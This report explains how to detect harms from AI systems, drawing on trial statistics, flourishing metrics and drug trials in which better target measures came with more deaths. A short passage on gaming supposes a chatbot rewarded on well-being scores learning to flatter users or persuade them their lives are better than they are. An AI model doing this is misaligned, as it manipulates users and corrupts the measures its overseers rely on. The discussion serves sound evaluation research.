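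*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that was too small to support its conclusion. The researchers compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although a calculation in their report showed that they needed 1,800. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. The trial had only a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile.

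Researchers can better judge safety by deciding in advance on a margin, the largest harm they would accept, and concluding that the system is acceptably safe only if the whole interval lies below it. From 2008 the FDA asked for this kind of evidence on new diabetes drugs. Before approval, a company had to show that its drug did not raise the risk of heart attacks, strokes and related deaths by 80% or more. It might then have to run another trial to rule out an increase of 30% or more.

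One company tested the drug semaglutide against the 80% limit in 3,297 patients and planned to continue until at least 122 of them had had one of these events. If a drug has no effect, researchers need about 42/(ln m)² events across both arms for a 90% chance of excluding a relative risk of m. For the 80% limit, m is 1.8, and this standard formula also gives 122 events.

| Increase in risk to rule out | Events needed |
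|---|---|
| 80% | 122 |
| 30% | 611 |
| 10% | 4,600 |
| 5% | 17,700 |

All-cause counts accumulate events faster than counts of a single cause, so a study needs fewer people to detect the same percentage change. In the veterans' programme, researchers would need about 104,000 people per arm to rule out a 10% rise in all deaths, compared with more than 800,000 to rule out a 10% rise in suicides. But a 10% rise in all deaths would mean 22 extra deaths per 10,000 people, four times as many as the programme would prevent by cutting suicides by a fifth. Total deaths can therefore work as a guardrail measure, an outcome that a change is not meant to improve but must not worsen by more than a stated amount. A study of feasible size can use total deaths to rule out a large harm, but not a harm just big enough to cancel a small benefit.

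The FDA later decided that its rule for diabetes drugs was too rigid. *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), the draft guidance that withdrew the rule, notes that none of the completed trials had found an increased risk of heart attacks and similar events. It instead asks companies for at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with a drug in late-stage trials, including enough older and sicker patients, and asks for larger safety studies only where there is a specific concern.

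Researchers often choose margins for convenience. *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?* cites a review of 67 trials that included death in the outcome, with margins from 0.4% to 19%. The paper's own search of trial protocols found only one that justified the margin on clinical grounds. *WIse CHoices in the ICU (WICH‐ICU)*, the plan for a Swedish trial of cutting unnecessary tests in intensive care, is unusually open about choosing its margin for practical reasons. It uses 3 percentage points, or 30 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, because 1 or 2 points would require a trial several times larger. The planners think a harm that large is implausible, and they track more sensitive safety outcomes that should worsen before deaths rise.

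### Effects on wellbeing scores

For scores such as mood or loneliness, a study with 80% power and one measurement per person needs 15.7/δ² people in each arm, where δ is the size of the effect in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people per arm. A study with 310 per arm can reliably detect only effects of about 0.22 or more, so if it finds no significant change in loneliness, it may have missed an effect several times larger than 0.05.

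Dilution also affects average scores. An average effect of 0.05 standard deviations could mean that a tenth of users changed by half a standard deviation and the rest didn't change. If researchers could identify the affected tenth in advance, they would need only 63 of them per arm, but they would have to screen 630 people per arm to find them. They would also need a good reason to believe that nobody else was affected.

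### Ways to manage with fewer people

Enrolling people at high risk increases the number of target events and often their share of all events. According to McCarthy and colleagues, veterans just below the programme's cut-off had a six-month suicide risk of 0.16% and a total risk of death of 3.2%. A study would need 4.7 million of these veterans per arm to detect a one-fifth fall in their suicides through total deaths, more than four times as many people as it would need in the highest-risk group. But results from people at high risk may not apply to those at lower risk, who have less to gain and may face the same harms.

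Researchers can also randomise people at the point where the system could begin to affect them. *More efficient, smaller multicancer screening trials* points out that a trial of a blood test is most efficient if researchers test everyone, then randomise only those who test positive to be told the result or not. Such trials are rare. A hospital could do something similar by showing or hiding each alert at random. Suppose a tenth of patients trigger an alert, showing it cuts their risk of death from 10% to 9%, and the other patients have a 1% risk. A trial of flagged patients would need about 13,500 per arm, and a trial of all patients about 285,000. But the smaller trial would miss any harm to patients who triggered no alert.

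Linked registries make it affordable to follow large numbers of people, though they do not reduce the number a study needs. McCarthy and colleagues used national records to establish whether 173,305 veterans had died. They had cause-of-death data for a smaller group of 152,515, partly because those records ended in 2018. Registry data often arrive late, and they include only what officials record, which is rarely mood or skill.

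Pooling several trials can reveal effects that are too small to detect in a single trial. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Only five found a significant fall in deaths, but all 24 together showed a reduction of 22%. Heijnsdijk and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of four bowel-screening trials with 458,000 participants, in which total deaths were 2.5% lower with screening (95% interval 0.8% to 4.1%). Their own simulation required more participants than that, which they attribute either to differences between the trials and the simulation or to luck.

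In *Powering cancer screening for overall mortality*, Prasad (2013) proposes that several countries run matching trials, each large enough to detect a change in deaths from the target cancer, and plan from the start to combine them to study total deaths. Prasad estimates that a single trial large enough for total deaths would need one to two million people and cost more than a billion dollars, but argues that this is only 1 to 2% of what US taxpayers spend on screening and its consequences. Pooling is harder for AI systems because developers may change a system between trials, in which case the combined result would describe a mixture of versions.

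For scores, measuring each person repeatedly is often the cheapest way to reduce the number of people a study needs. Suppose any two measurements of the same person correlate at 0.6. If researchers measure everyone once before the study and five times during it, average the five and adjust for the starting score, they need 32% as many people. The 6,300 per arm falls to about 2,000, and a study with 310 per arm can detect an effect of about 0.13 instead of 0.22. However, frequent surveys may cause people to drop out, and averaging can hide an effect that appears only at the end.

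### When a narrower outcome is better

Yusuf and Negassa (2002), in *Choice of clinical outcomes in randomized trials of heart failure therapies*, prefer to use deaths or illness from a specific cause as the main outcome, provided the outcome makes biological sense and researchers can classify it consistently and without bias. Such outcomes respond more to treatment, and chance variation in unrelated events is less likely to produce a false conclusion. Yusuf and Negassa also want the other outcomes reported separately. Sasieni and Wald agree, and would then apply the separate estimates of benefit and harm to each population that might receive the treatment.

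This argument is good for a drug whose action doctors understand, but weaker for an AI system that could affect people in many ways, because its developers may not know which separate outcomes to count. Bias is also harder to avoid, because staff in a trial of an AI alert know whether they saw one, and this may influence what they record. In a drug trial with a placebo, the doctor who records the cause of death doesn't know which patients received the drug.

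One solution is to count all deaths, but only during the period when the intervention is most likely to affect them. In trials of tranexamic acid after injury or childbirth, most deaths from bleeding occurred within two days. Brenner, Arribas and colleagues found that early treatment cut bleeding deaths by 28%, all deaths within 48 hours by 19%, and all deaths by 14%. The 48-hour count required no judgement about cause and diluted the effect less than the count of all deaths did. However, it could miss a later harm. Among the women who had given birth, deaths after 48 hours were 81% higher with the drug, with an interval from 8% lower to 255% higher.

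Researchers can also choose a moderately broad outcome, such as all injuries or all deaths from external causes. For a suicide-prevention programme, deaths from external causes would include suicides that a coroner had recorded as accidents, but leave out most deaths from cancer and heart disease. If the veterans' programme prevented only suicides, a trial using this outcome would need about three times as many people as one counting suicides alone. But better care might also prevent overdoses and other accidents. If all external-cause deaths fell by a fifth, the trial would need 44,000 people per arm, about a third of the number needed when counting suicides alone.

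Whether a broader count helps depends on how much the intervention changes the added events, how common they are, and how often they happen to the same people as the original ones. *Decision tool and Sample Size Calculator for composite endpoints* (Bofill Roig, Cortés Martínez and Gómez Melis, 2020) illustrates the last point with a trial of stents, the tubes that hold arteries open. A count that combined repeat procedures with heart attacks and cardiac deaths needed 2,187 patients if the events seldom happened to the same people and 3,076 if they usually did. In the second case, counting repeat procedures alone needed fewer patients. In the veterans' programme, the events cannot overlap because a person can die only once. The broader count would need fewer people than suicide alone if deaths from other external causes fell by more than about 8%.

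## Choosing, combining and weighing a set of outcomes

A short list of outcomes can miss a serious harm, but a long one costs more to measure, produces more false alarms and makes it harder to judge the overall effect when some outcomes improve and others get worse. Evaluators have to choose the outcomes and decide how to interpret mixed results before they see any data.

### What to include

Designers can start from published lists of what makes a life go well. The engineering body IEEE wrote one of the first for AI, a voluntary standard called IEEE 7010-2020. *IEEE 7010* (Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues, 2020), a paper by people who helped write the standard, explains how an organisation would use it. The organisation first asks users and other affected people what the system might do to them. It then chooses indicators from twelve domains, which include health, work, education, community,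 culture, government and the environment, and records its reason for each choice. It collects data before and after people start using the system, from those users and from similar people who don't use it, and uses the results to improve the system. This comparison is weaker than a randomised trial, because people who adopt a system may differ from those who don't. When they wrote the paper, Schiff and colleagues knew of no organisation that had used the standard.

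*On the promotion of human flourishing* (VanderWeele, 2017) proposes a shorter list of outcomes for research in medicine and the social sciences. Its main domains are happiness and life satisfaction, mental and physical health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close relationships. VanderWeele argues that nearly everyone wants these things and values them for their own sake. The list also includes financial and material stability, since the other goods may not last without it. People answer two questions about each of the six domains on a scale from 0 to 10. *Flourishing Considerations for AI* (VanderWeele and Teubner, 2026) suggests using the same questions to evaluate AI products, ideally in randomised trials.

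*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) adapts this list into Flourishing Metrics, which cover physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. "Spiritual" covers meaning, hope and moral purpose, with or without religion, and "planetary" covers the state of the natural world. The metrics combine survey questions with records, such as those of workplace injuries, household debt and air quality.

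These lists describe a good life in general, so they can miss a particular system's effects. None of VanderWeele's 12 questions would reveal that doctors had become worse at reading scans without AI, or that a chatbot's users had come to believe more falsehoods. Some lists also include outcomes, such as air quality, in which a trial of one app would be very unlikely to detect a change. Designers can fill the gaps by asking what people gave up to use the system, what they can still do without it, and how it affects people who don't use it. A broad count, such as all hospital admissions, can then catch some harms that nobody listed.

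Existing measures of AI ethics are little help with this. Rismani and colleagues found that about 90% of the measures they collected concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. The rest covered the other seven principles in their review, which included doing good and avoiding harm.

### How well survey scales work

A scale should give similar scores when nothing has changed, and its questions should be about what it is meant to measure. *How (Not) to Measure Loneliness* (Maes, Qualter and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the eight most common loneliness scales and found that all of them include items that don't measure loneliness. In many of the scales and subscales, about half the items have this problem. The UCLA scale, the most widely used, has only two such items out of 20, one of which is "I am an outgoing person".

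Maes and colleagues also found little evidence on whether people get similar scores when they take the scales twice. *Hikikomori in the Middle East*, a study of social withdrawal, cites a correlation of 0.71 between repeated UCLA scores in a sample of older people. If random error explains all of the shortfall from 1, a study needs about 40% more people than it would with an error-free scale. To detect a true effect of 0.05 standard deviations, it would need about 8,800 people per arm instead of 6,300.

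Random error makes effects harder to detect, but a change in how people understand a question can produce a false effect. For example, the UCLA Loneliness Scale includes the item "There are people I can talk to". Someone who starts using an AI companion might begin to count it as one of those people, which would improve their loneliness score even if they felt no less lonely and saw their friends less. Researchers can check for this by adding questions explicitly about human contact.

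Evaluators can also ask people directly whether they feel lonely. In *One Lone Item*, Maher, Dragostinov and colleagues examine a single direct question as an alternative to scales that avoid the word "lonely" for fear of bias. Short scales can work well. *Evaluating Loneliness Measurements across the European Union* tested three measures on 25,646 people in 27 countries. Scores on a three-item UCLA scale were comparable across all the countries, unlike scores on a six-item scale.

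Life satisfaction is simpler to measure. Researchers usually ask people how satisfied they are with their life as a whole, from 0 to 10. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recommends this question as the primary measure of subjective well-being. One advantage is that people decide for themselves how much health, money or friendship counts. But VanderWeele points out that a person can be satisfied with life while having no meaningful relationships or depending entirely on narcotics. A chatbot that made people content with fewer friends could therefore do well on this measure.

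Some important outcomes have no established measure. VanderWeele had to write new questions about character, including one on whether people always act to promote good in all circumstances. A person who became more honest about their own failings might give themselves a lower score. The OECD's *Cross-cutting experimental module and question banks* finds too little evidence to recommend a single measure of harmony in one's life or of emotional connection to nature.

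Surveys are least reliable when they ask people to judge what caused a change in their lives. In MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026), 79% of 1,025 Americans said AI had influenced their lives positively overall, and about 4% said negatively. Respondents cannot know how their lives would have gone without AI. A randomised trial avoids this problem because participants only have to report how they are.

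### Why researchers add records of behaviour

People are also poor at reporting how they spend their time. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies that compared people's estimates of their phone, internet or social media use with automatic logs. The correlation was 0.38, so differences in logged use accounted for only about 14% of the variation in the estimates. The average estimate fell within 5% of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. The rest were split evenly between overestimates and underestimates, so researchers cannot correct the error with a standard adjustment.

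Errors in self-reported use may also depend on how people feel. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared self-reported and logged use in 495 adolescents. Those who reported more social media use had slightly more symptoms such as anxiety and depression, but those with more logged use did not. Unhappy adolescents may overestimate their use, and researchers who relied on their estimates could then mistake this error for an effect of social media.

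Logs cannot fully replace surveys. A phone's log omits time on other devices, and it cannot show whether an evening of messages left someone comforted or miserable. *Sensor-Based Assessment of Social Isolation and Loneliness in Older Adults* notes that researchers who try to detect loneliness with sensors use questionnaires as the ground truth. Administrative records can be ambiguous too. Ruan and colleagues warn that increased use of support services could mean that people are doing worse or that help has become easier to get.

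Survey answers and records of behavior are most useful when they disagree. Ruan and colleagues describe a person whose loneliness score stays the same while they spend fewer hours with loved ones and have fewer people to call when ill. A loneliness survey would miss this loss, but a record of time spent with others could reveal part of it.

### False alarms

Suppose researchers test a system that has no effect on any of 20 unrelated outcomes. Each test has a 5% chance of producing a significant result by luck. The chance of at least one false finding is

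1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%. About half of such findings will look like harms. A critic could use one to condemn a harmless system, and its developer could use another to advertise it.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. With 20 outcomes, a result counts only if its p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the system has no effect, is 0.0025 or less. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, even when the outcomes are related. But it also makes real effects harder to detect. A study with 80% power to detect an effect on one outcome would have only 41% power after this correction, and would need about 90% more people to get back to 80%.

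In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict method. It limits the expected share of findings that are false, instead of the chance of any false finding at all. Researchers rank the m p-values from smallest to largest and compare the one in position k with 0.05 × k/m. They find the last p-value that is within its limit, and count that result and every one above it. A chatbot trial with eight outcomes might produce these invented results:

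| Outcome | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time with friends | 0.001 | 0.00625 |
| Loneliness | 0.014 | 0.01250 |
| Sleep | 0.018 | 0.01875 |
| Dependence on the chatbot | 0.022 | 0.02500 |
| Mood | 0.041 | 0.03125 |
| Skill without help | 0.200 | 0.03750 |
| Accuracy of beliefs | 0.450 | 0.04375 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.700 | 0.05000 |

Without correction, five results are significant. The Bonferroni limit is 0.00625 for every outcome, and only time with friends is within it. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg method, the first four are significant. Loneliness is above its own limit but still counts because dependence on the chatbot, further down the list, is within its limit. The method keeps the expected share of false findings to 5% or less if the outcomes are unrelated or have common forms of positive correlation.

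Corrections for multiple testing, meant to prevent false claims of benefit, can also hide harms. A harm with a p-value of 0.008 is significant after a Bonferroni correction for five outcomes, where the limit is 0.01, but not for 20. A developer could therefore hide it by adding 15 outcomes that the system was never likely to affect. For possible harms, it often makes sense to use a less strict method, treat a finding as a reason to investigate, and repeat the test on new people.

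Researchers can limit this kind of manipulation by preregistering their outcomes and analysis plan, which means publishing them before the study begins. They can also group the outcomes into families by question, such as "does the chatbot affect relationships?", and correct for multiple comparisons within each family. With 20 unrelated outcomes in five families of four, the Bonferroni limit rises from 0.0025 to 0.0125, but the chance of a false finding somewhere in the study rises to 22%. Preregistration matters here because researchers who formed the families afterwards could put an unwelcome result in a large family, where the limit is stricter.

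### Averaging outcomes into an index

Researchers can avoid some of these tests by averaging related outcomes into an index. They first convert each outcome to standard deviation units and reverse scales where necessary so that a higher score is always better. An average also has less random variation than a single outcome, because errors in different outcomes partly cancel.

The size of this advantage depends on how closely the outcomes are related. Let there be K outcomes, each with a variance of 1, and let every pair have a correlation of r. The variance of their sum is the K separate variances plus the covariances of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs, or K + K(K − 1)r. Averaging divides the sum by K, and therefore its variance by K²:

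variance of the average = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

For eight outcomes with a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the index is (1 + 7 × 0.3)/8 = 0.39. If a system improves all eight by 0.05 standard deviations, a study needs about 2,400 people per arm to detect the change in the index, which is 39% of the 6,300 it would need for one outcome. Adding more outcomes would help only a little, because the variance would stay above 0.3 and the study would still need at least 1,900 people per arm.

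The same index works badly when a system helps in some ways and harms in others. Suppose seven outcomes improve by 0.05 and the eighth worsens by 0.30. The average change is

(7 × 0.05 − 0.30) / 8 = 0.006

which looks like no effect. A study would need about 156,000 people per arm to distinguish it from zero. To detect the loss of 0.30 by itself, even with a Bonferroni correction for eight outcomes, it would need only about 280. Mixed effects like these are common, as when people who quit a social media platform feel better but know less about the news. An index is therefore safest for outcomes that should move together, such as several measures of mood, and researchers should publish every component beside it.

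A geometric mean can reduce the problem. According to Ruan and colleagues, the Flourishing AI Benchmark scores chatbots' replies on seven dimensions and combines the scores with a geometric mean, the seventh root of their product. A model that scored 90 on six dimensions and 20 on the seventh would have an ordinary average of 80 and a geometric mean of 73. The geometric mean gives the low score more weight, but a reader who saw only the 73 would still have little idea how low that score was.

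### Combining events of unequal importance

Medical researchers often face a mixture of deaths and less serious events. Suppose a hospital tests a sepsis alert on 1,000 patients and compares them with 1,000 others:

| | Without the alert | With the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Died | 50 | 55 |
| Went to intensive care and survived | 150 | 120 |
| Neither | 800 | 825 |

A composite outcome of "death or intensive care" falls 12.5%, from 200 to 175, even though five more patients die. The composite treats the two events as equally bad, and the milder one, intensive care, has more effect on the total because it is more common. The global index in a large trial of hormone therapy also gave equal weight to death and several illnesses.

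In 2012 the statistician Stuart Pocock and colleagues proposed the win ratio, which puts the most serious event first. Researchers compare every patient in one group with every patient in the other. If one died and the other lived, the survivor wins. If both lived or both died, the researchers compare them on the next event. The win ratio is the number of wins for the treated group divided by its losses. (In a real trial, researchers would usually also compare how long each patient survived.) The hospital's data give a million pairs:

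| What decides the pair | Wins for the alert | Losses for the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 47,250 | 52,250 |
| Intensive care | 123,750 | 96,000 |
| Total | 171,000 | 148,250 |

The win ratio is 171,000/148,250, or 1.15, which still favours the alert. Most pairs tie on death and go on to the next comparison, so putting death first did not make it decisive. Readers need the results for each event to see that the alert did worse on death, the most important outcome.

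Quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, make explicit how much one event counts relative to another. Researchers give each state of health a value, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead, and multiply it by the time a person spends in that state. The values come from surveys. For example, if people consider ten years with a condition as good as eight years in full health, the condition's value is 0.8. Suppose each death in the sepsis example loses 8 QALYs and each stay in intensive care loses 0.2. The alert then loses 40 QALYs through the five extra deaths and gains 6 by avoiding 30 stays. The gain would offset the loss only if each stay lost more than 1.3 QALYs, and doctors can debate whether that is plausible.

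QALYs measure health, so they leave out most of what a feed or a chatbot might change. Some economists instead use the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. It covers anything that affects how satisfied people are. Ruan and colleagues object that a single summary score makes it hard to see a decline in one part of life.

### Guardrails in product tests

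Technology companies often test a product change by giving it to a random group of users. They commonly name one or a few measures that the change should improve, and guardrail measures, such as crashes, complaints or cancellations, each with its own margin for how much worse it may get. The company then only has to decide how many extra complaints it will tolerate, rather than how many extra clicks are worth one complaint.

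As with the FDA's limits for diabetes drugs, the company should require evidence that any harm is smaller than the margin. Suppose the margin for each of eight guardrails is 0.05 standard deviations. If the change does no harm, a test with 6,300 people per arm has an 80% chance of showing this for any one guardrail. If the eight results are independent, the chance of showing it for all of them is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. To raise this to 80%, the company would need about 12,000 people per arm.

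Guardrails do not need a Bonferroni correction if the company launches a change only when all of them pass. A change that worsens sleep by the full margin has a 2.5% chance of passing the sleep test by luck, and adding other guardrails cannot raise the chance of a launch. The correction is necessary if the company treats an improvement in any one of several measures as a reason to launch.

A large online service can easily find 12,000 users, but its logs contain few measures of sleep, friendship or skill. It would have to survey people, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Losses within the margin can also add up. Ten changes that each worsened sleep by 0.04 standard deviations could together worsen it by 0.40. The company could detect this by comparing current users with a randomly chosen group who had received none of the changes.

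The protection also depends on how wide the margins are, and the company that sets them has an incentive to make them wide. Rismani and colleagues found that AI ethics measures rarely came with guidance on what level should lead developers to change a system or decide against deploying it.

### Who sets the weights

When some outcomes improve and others worsen, the overall result depends on how much weight each one gets. In the index of eight outcomes above, equal weights of 12.5% produced a tiny overall gain. If the outcome that worsened gets more than one seventh of the weight (14.3%), the gain becomes a loss. A difference this small could decide whether a company launches the system.

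Giving every domain equal weight is also a choice. VanderWeele proposes simply adding the scores because there is "no clear way of weighting across domains", but calls this "not entirely adequate", since money may matter more to people below the poverty line. The result also depends on how designers divide life into domains. If they split health into physical and mental health, each as a full domain, health would count twice as much. The Human Flourishing Program, the Harvard group behind the questions, calls them a "crude assessment" and suggests reporting an average for each domain.

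When people rate their life satisfaction, they decide for themselves how much each part of life counts. This respects differences between people but doesn't protect them from harms they don't notice. Ruan and colleagues would have society choose the weights instead. Their formula for total flourishing is a weighted sum of the six dimensions, with weights that add up to 1 and reflect "societal weighting preferences". Designers can also give some people more weight than others, for example to favour the worst off. Ruan and colleagues want affected people to help set the weights, so that the organisation deploying the system doesn't decide alone, but they don't say what should happen when those people disagree.

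They define Return on Flourishing as the change in flourishing divided by the resources spent. Their formula subtracts the score before a change from the score after it, but they say elsewhere that the result should be compared with what would otherwise have happened, which requires a control group or a good substitute. A ratio can also favour small, cheap projects. A reminder that costs £1 and adds 0.01 points has twice the return of a programme that costs £100 and adds 0.5 points, even though the programme helps each person 50 times as much.

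A deeper disagreement is whether gains in one part of life can pay for losses in another. With QALYs or a simple index they always can, at some rate. Ruan and colleagues want to limit this. They would normally approve an AI system only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Its overall return is positive.
- No important dimension falls below a floor agreed in advance.
- No group that it substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
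- The result holds under other reasonable weights, measures and periods of time.
- It does at least as well as any feasible alternative design.

They imagine a company that introduces generative AI, affecting 2,000 roles. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers feel less secure and find less meaning in their jobs. This would count as a success in a normal business review. Under their rules, the company would have to redesign the work, for example by guaranteeing retraining and involving staff in decisions, and then test it again.

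Floors prevent a large financial gain from hiding a serious loss. But a floor on the level of well-being permits a big fall among people who start far above it, unless the rule on unacceptable losses prohibits that fall. The floor could also block a system that helps people who are already below it. Random variation can also trigger the rules. If designers check six dimensions in four groups and treat any significant fall as a breach, a harmless system would have a 46% chance of failing at least one of the 24 comparisons, assuming the results are unrelated. A rule that rejects systems only for losses larger than a stated margin would cause fewer false rejections, but it would need larger studies to be reliable.

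Ruan and colleagues say they have not calibrated the weights or tested the framework in a field trial, and they call for business pilots before anyone uses it for high-stakes decisions.

### Paternalism and gaming

Critics can object that broad targets let researchers impose their own idea of a good life. Some indicators carry strong assumptions. Ruan and colleagues suggest divorce rates and birth rates as signs of relational well-being, but a lower divorce rate could mean that more people are trapped in bad marriages, and many people are happy without children. VanderWeele and Teubner think social and relational chatbots weaken people's capacity for human relationships, so they want companies to stop developing most or all of them. Many adults who use these chatbots would say that using them is their own decision.

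VanderWeele replies that nearly everybody wants the domains on the list, whatever else they value. This is more convincing for health and close relationships than for a particular definition of virtue. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes designing AI to support human flourishing. Ruan and colleagues describe their approach as pluralistic and directed by users, which would leave people more room to choose their own goals.

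The objection also depends on how developers use the results. Publishing a chatbot's effect on loneliness informs users without restricting anyone, whereas withdrawing the chatbot, or training it to steer people towards a researcher's idea of meaning, takes a decision away from them. Judging a product only by how often people return is not neutral either, since it favours whatever keeps them coming back. The case for overriding users' choices is strongest when the users are children, when the harm falls on others, or when users would choose differently if they knew the effects.

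Developers, or the systems they train, could also game a broad target. A chatbot rewarded for high well-being scores might learn to flatter users just before the survey, or persuade them their lives are better than they are. An employer could reduce recorded sick leave by making staff afraid to take it. Adding more outcomes makes gaming harder, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem suggests that a system can still sacrifice whatever the list leaves out if it optimises hard enough.

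Ruan and colleagues partly accept this. They propose that future AI systems optimise for flourishing directly, but say their measure is not ready to serve as a reward and should not override people's rights. Developers could make gaming harder by combining surveys with records, because a system would then have to distort both. They could also keep some outcomes out of training and ask an outside group to measure them. If only the outcomes used in training improved, the system might have learned to raise the scores without helping people.

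## Drug and screening trials that counted all deaths

Medical researchers came to rely on all-cause mortality after several treatments improved the measures doctors were targeting, but more patients died. The clearest cases are four trials of drugs for heart disease and diabetes. Cancer screening has much smaller effects on total deaths, and researchers still disagree about whether to judge it by all-cause mortality.

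| Trial | Target measure | Result on the target | Died, treated group | Died, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) | Extra heartbeats | Suppressed | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| WHO clofibrate trial | Cholesterol | 9% lower | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| ILLUMINATE | HDL ("good") cholesterol | 72% higher | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| ACCORD | HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar | 6.4% instead of 7.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% |

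### Four treatments with unexpected deaths

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s gave them drugs to suppress the beats. CAST tested whether this saved lives. Its investigators randomised only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed. NEJM Clinician (1991) reported that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The trial's safety board had found the excess in interim data in April 1989, and the investigators stopped both drugs.

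Most of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythms, the problem the drugs were supposed to prevent, so counting only those deaths would have revealed the danger. A study of non-fatal side effects would not have revealed it, because fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. A second trial tested a third drug, moricizine. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, that trial also ended early, in 1992, because more patients died on the drug.

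CAST studied a narrow population, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 reappraisal, argues that doctors applied the trial's result too widely. The paper accepts the warning against flecainide for people with a previous heart attack and a weak heart, but objects to extending it to heart conditions the trial did not study.

The clofibrate trial is harder to interpret. Researchers in Edinburgh, Budapest and Prague recruited healthy men aged 30 to 59 whose cholesterol was in the top third of those tested. They gave clofibrate to 5,331 of the men and olive oil capsules to 5,296, for an average of about five years. *A co-operative trial in the primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease* (Oliver, Heady and colleagues, 1978) reports 20% less heart disease with the drug, entirely because of fewer non-fatal heart attacks. During the trial or within a year of leaving it, 162 men died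 in the clofibrate group and 127 in the control group.

The trial ran for its planned length, and the final tables of deaths showed the excess. Deaths from heart disease were similar in the two groups, at 54 and 48. The largest proportional difference was in deaths from diseases of the liver, gallbladder and intestines, including cancers, which killed 19 men on clofibrate and 7 in the control group. The drug also appeared to cause gallstones, for which surgeons removed the gallbladders of 59 men on clofibrate and 24 in the control group.

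The main control group may have had unusually few deaths from liver and bowel conditions by chance. The researchers had also given olive oil to 5,118 men with low cholesterol. These men's age-adjusted death rate from the same conditions was 0.65 per 1,000 a year, close to the 0.75 among men on clofibrate and well above the 0.17 in the main control group. Oliver and colleagues pointed this out, but still advised against using the drug to prevent heart disease in the general population.

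Longer follow-up did not resolve the question. *W.H.O. cooperative trial on primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease using clofibrate* (1980) found 25% more deaths in the clofibrate group after 9.6 years, with no single disease responsible. *WHO cooperative trial on primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease with clofibrate* (1984) reports that the excess had fallen to 11% after 13.2 years, with no excess in the last four. *Fifteen year mortality in Coronary Drug Project patients* reports that, in another trial, men given clofibrate after a heart attack had a death rate similar to that of men on placebo. Clofibrate may have killed some healthy men, but the evidence is weaker than the first result suggested. The evidence that fewer heart attacks did not lead to fewer deaths is much stronger.

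ILLUMINATE tested torcetrapib, which raises HDL cholesterol. All 15,067 patients took a statin, and half also took torcetrapib. The trial was due to last four and a half years, but the manufacturer, Pfizer, halted it in December 2006. The medical news service MDedge reported that an interim analysis had found 82 deaths in the torcetrapib group and 51 in the statin-only group.

In the final data, 49 patients on torcetrapib and 35 in the comparison group had died of heart or circulatory disease. Another 40 and 20, respectively, had died of other causes. The difference in heart and circulatory deaths could easily have been due to chance, and more than half of the excess deaths were from causes the drug was not meant to treat. Heart attacks and similar events, the trial's primary outcome, were also more common with torcetrapib (6.2% of patients, against 5.0%), so that outcome alone would have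 exposed part of the harm.

Nobody has established how torcetrapib killed people. The rise in blood pressure it caused seemed a likely explanation, but the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) reports that patients with the largest rises died less often than the rest (0.9% against 1.5%). The investigators also suspected a rise in aldosterone, a hormone that controls salt balance, but could not confirm it.

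ACCORD tested a treatment goal instead of a new drug. People with diabetes who have higher blood sugar also have more heart disease, so doctors expected that bringing blood sugar close to normal would help. The investigators assigned 10,251 patients at high risk to an HbA1c goal of either below 6.0% or between 7.0% and 7.9%. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reported that 257 patients with the lower goal died, compared with 203 in the other group. The safety board recommended ending the intensive treatment after about three and a half years.

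The primary outcome, which combined non-fatal heart attacks, non-fatal strokes and deaths from heart or circulatory disease, did not reveal the extra deaths. It occurred in 352 patients on intensive treatment and 371 on standard treatment. *Does intensive therapy of type 2 diabetes help or harm?* (Hoogwerf, 2008) reports 186 non-fatal heart attacks with intensive treatment and 235 with standard treatment. This reduction concealed a rise in cardiovascular deaths. Hoogwerf, one of the investigators, writes that neither a particular drug nor episodes of low blood sugar just before death explained the extra deaths.

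The ACCORD result was only just significant, with an interval from 1% to 46% more deaths. The ADVANCE trial divided 11,140 patients between intensive treatment, with an HbA1c goal of 6.5%, and usual treatment. It found 7% fewer deaths with intensive treatment (interval from 17% fewer to 6% more). The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, so the harm may have come from how low ACCORD's goal was or how its doctors pursued it. NEJM Clinician reported that the excess in ACCORD persisted at five years, when 7.6% of the intensive group and 6.4% of the comparison group had died, even though doctors had by then relaxed the goal.

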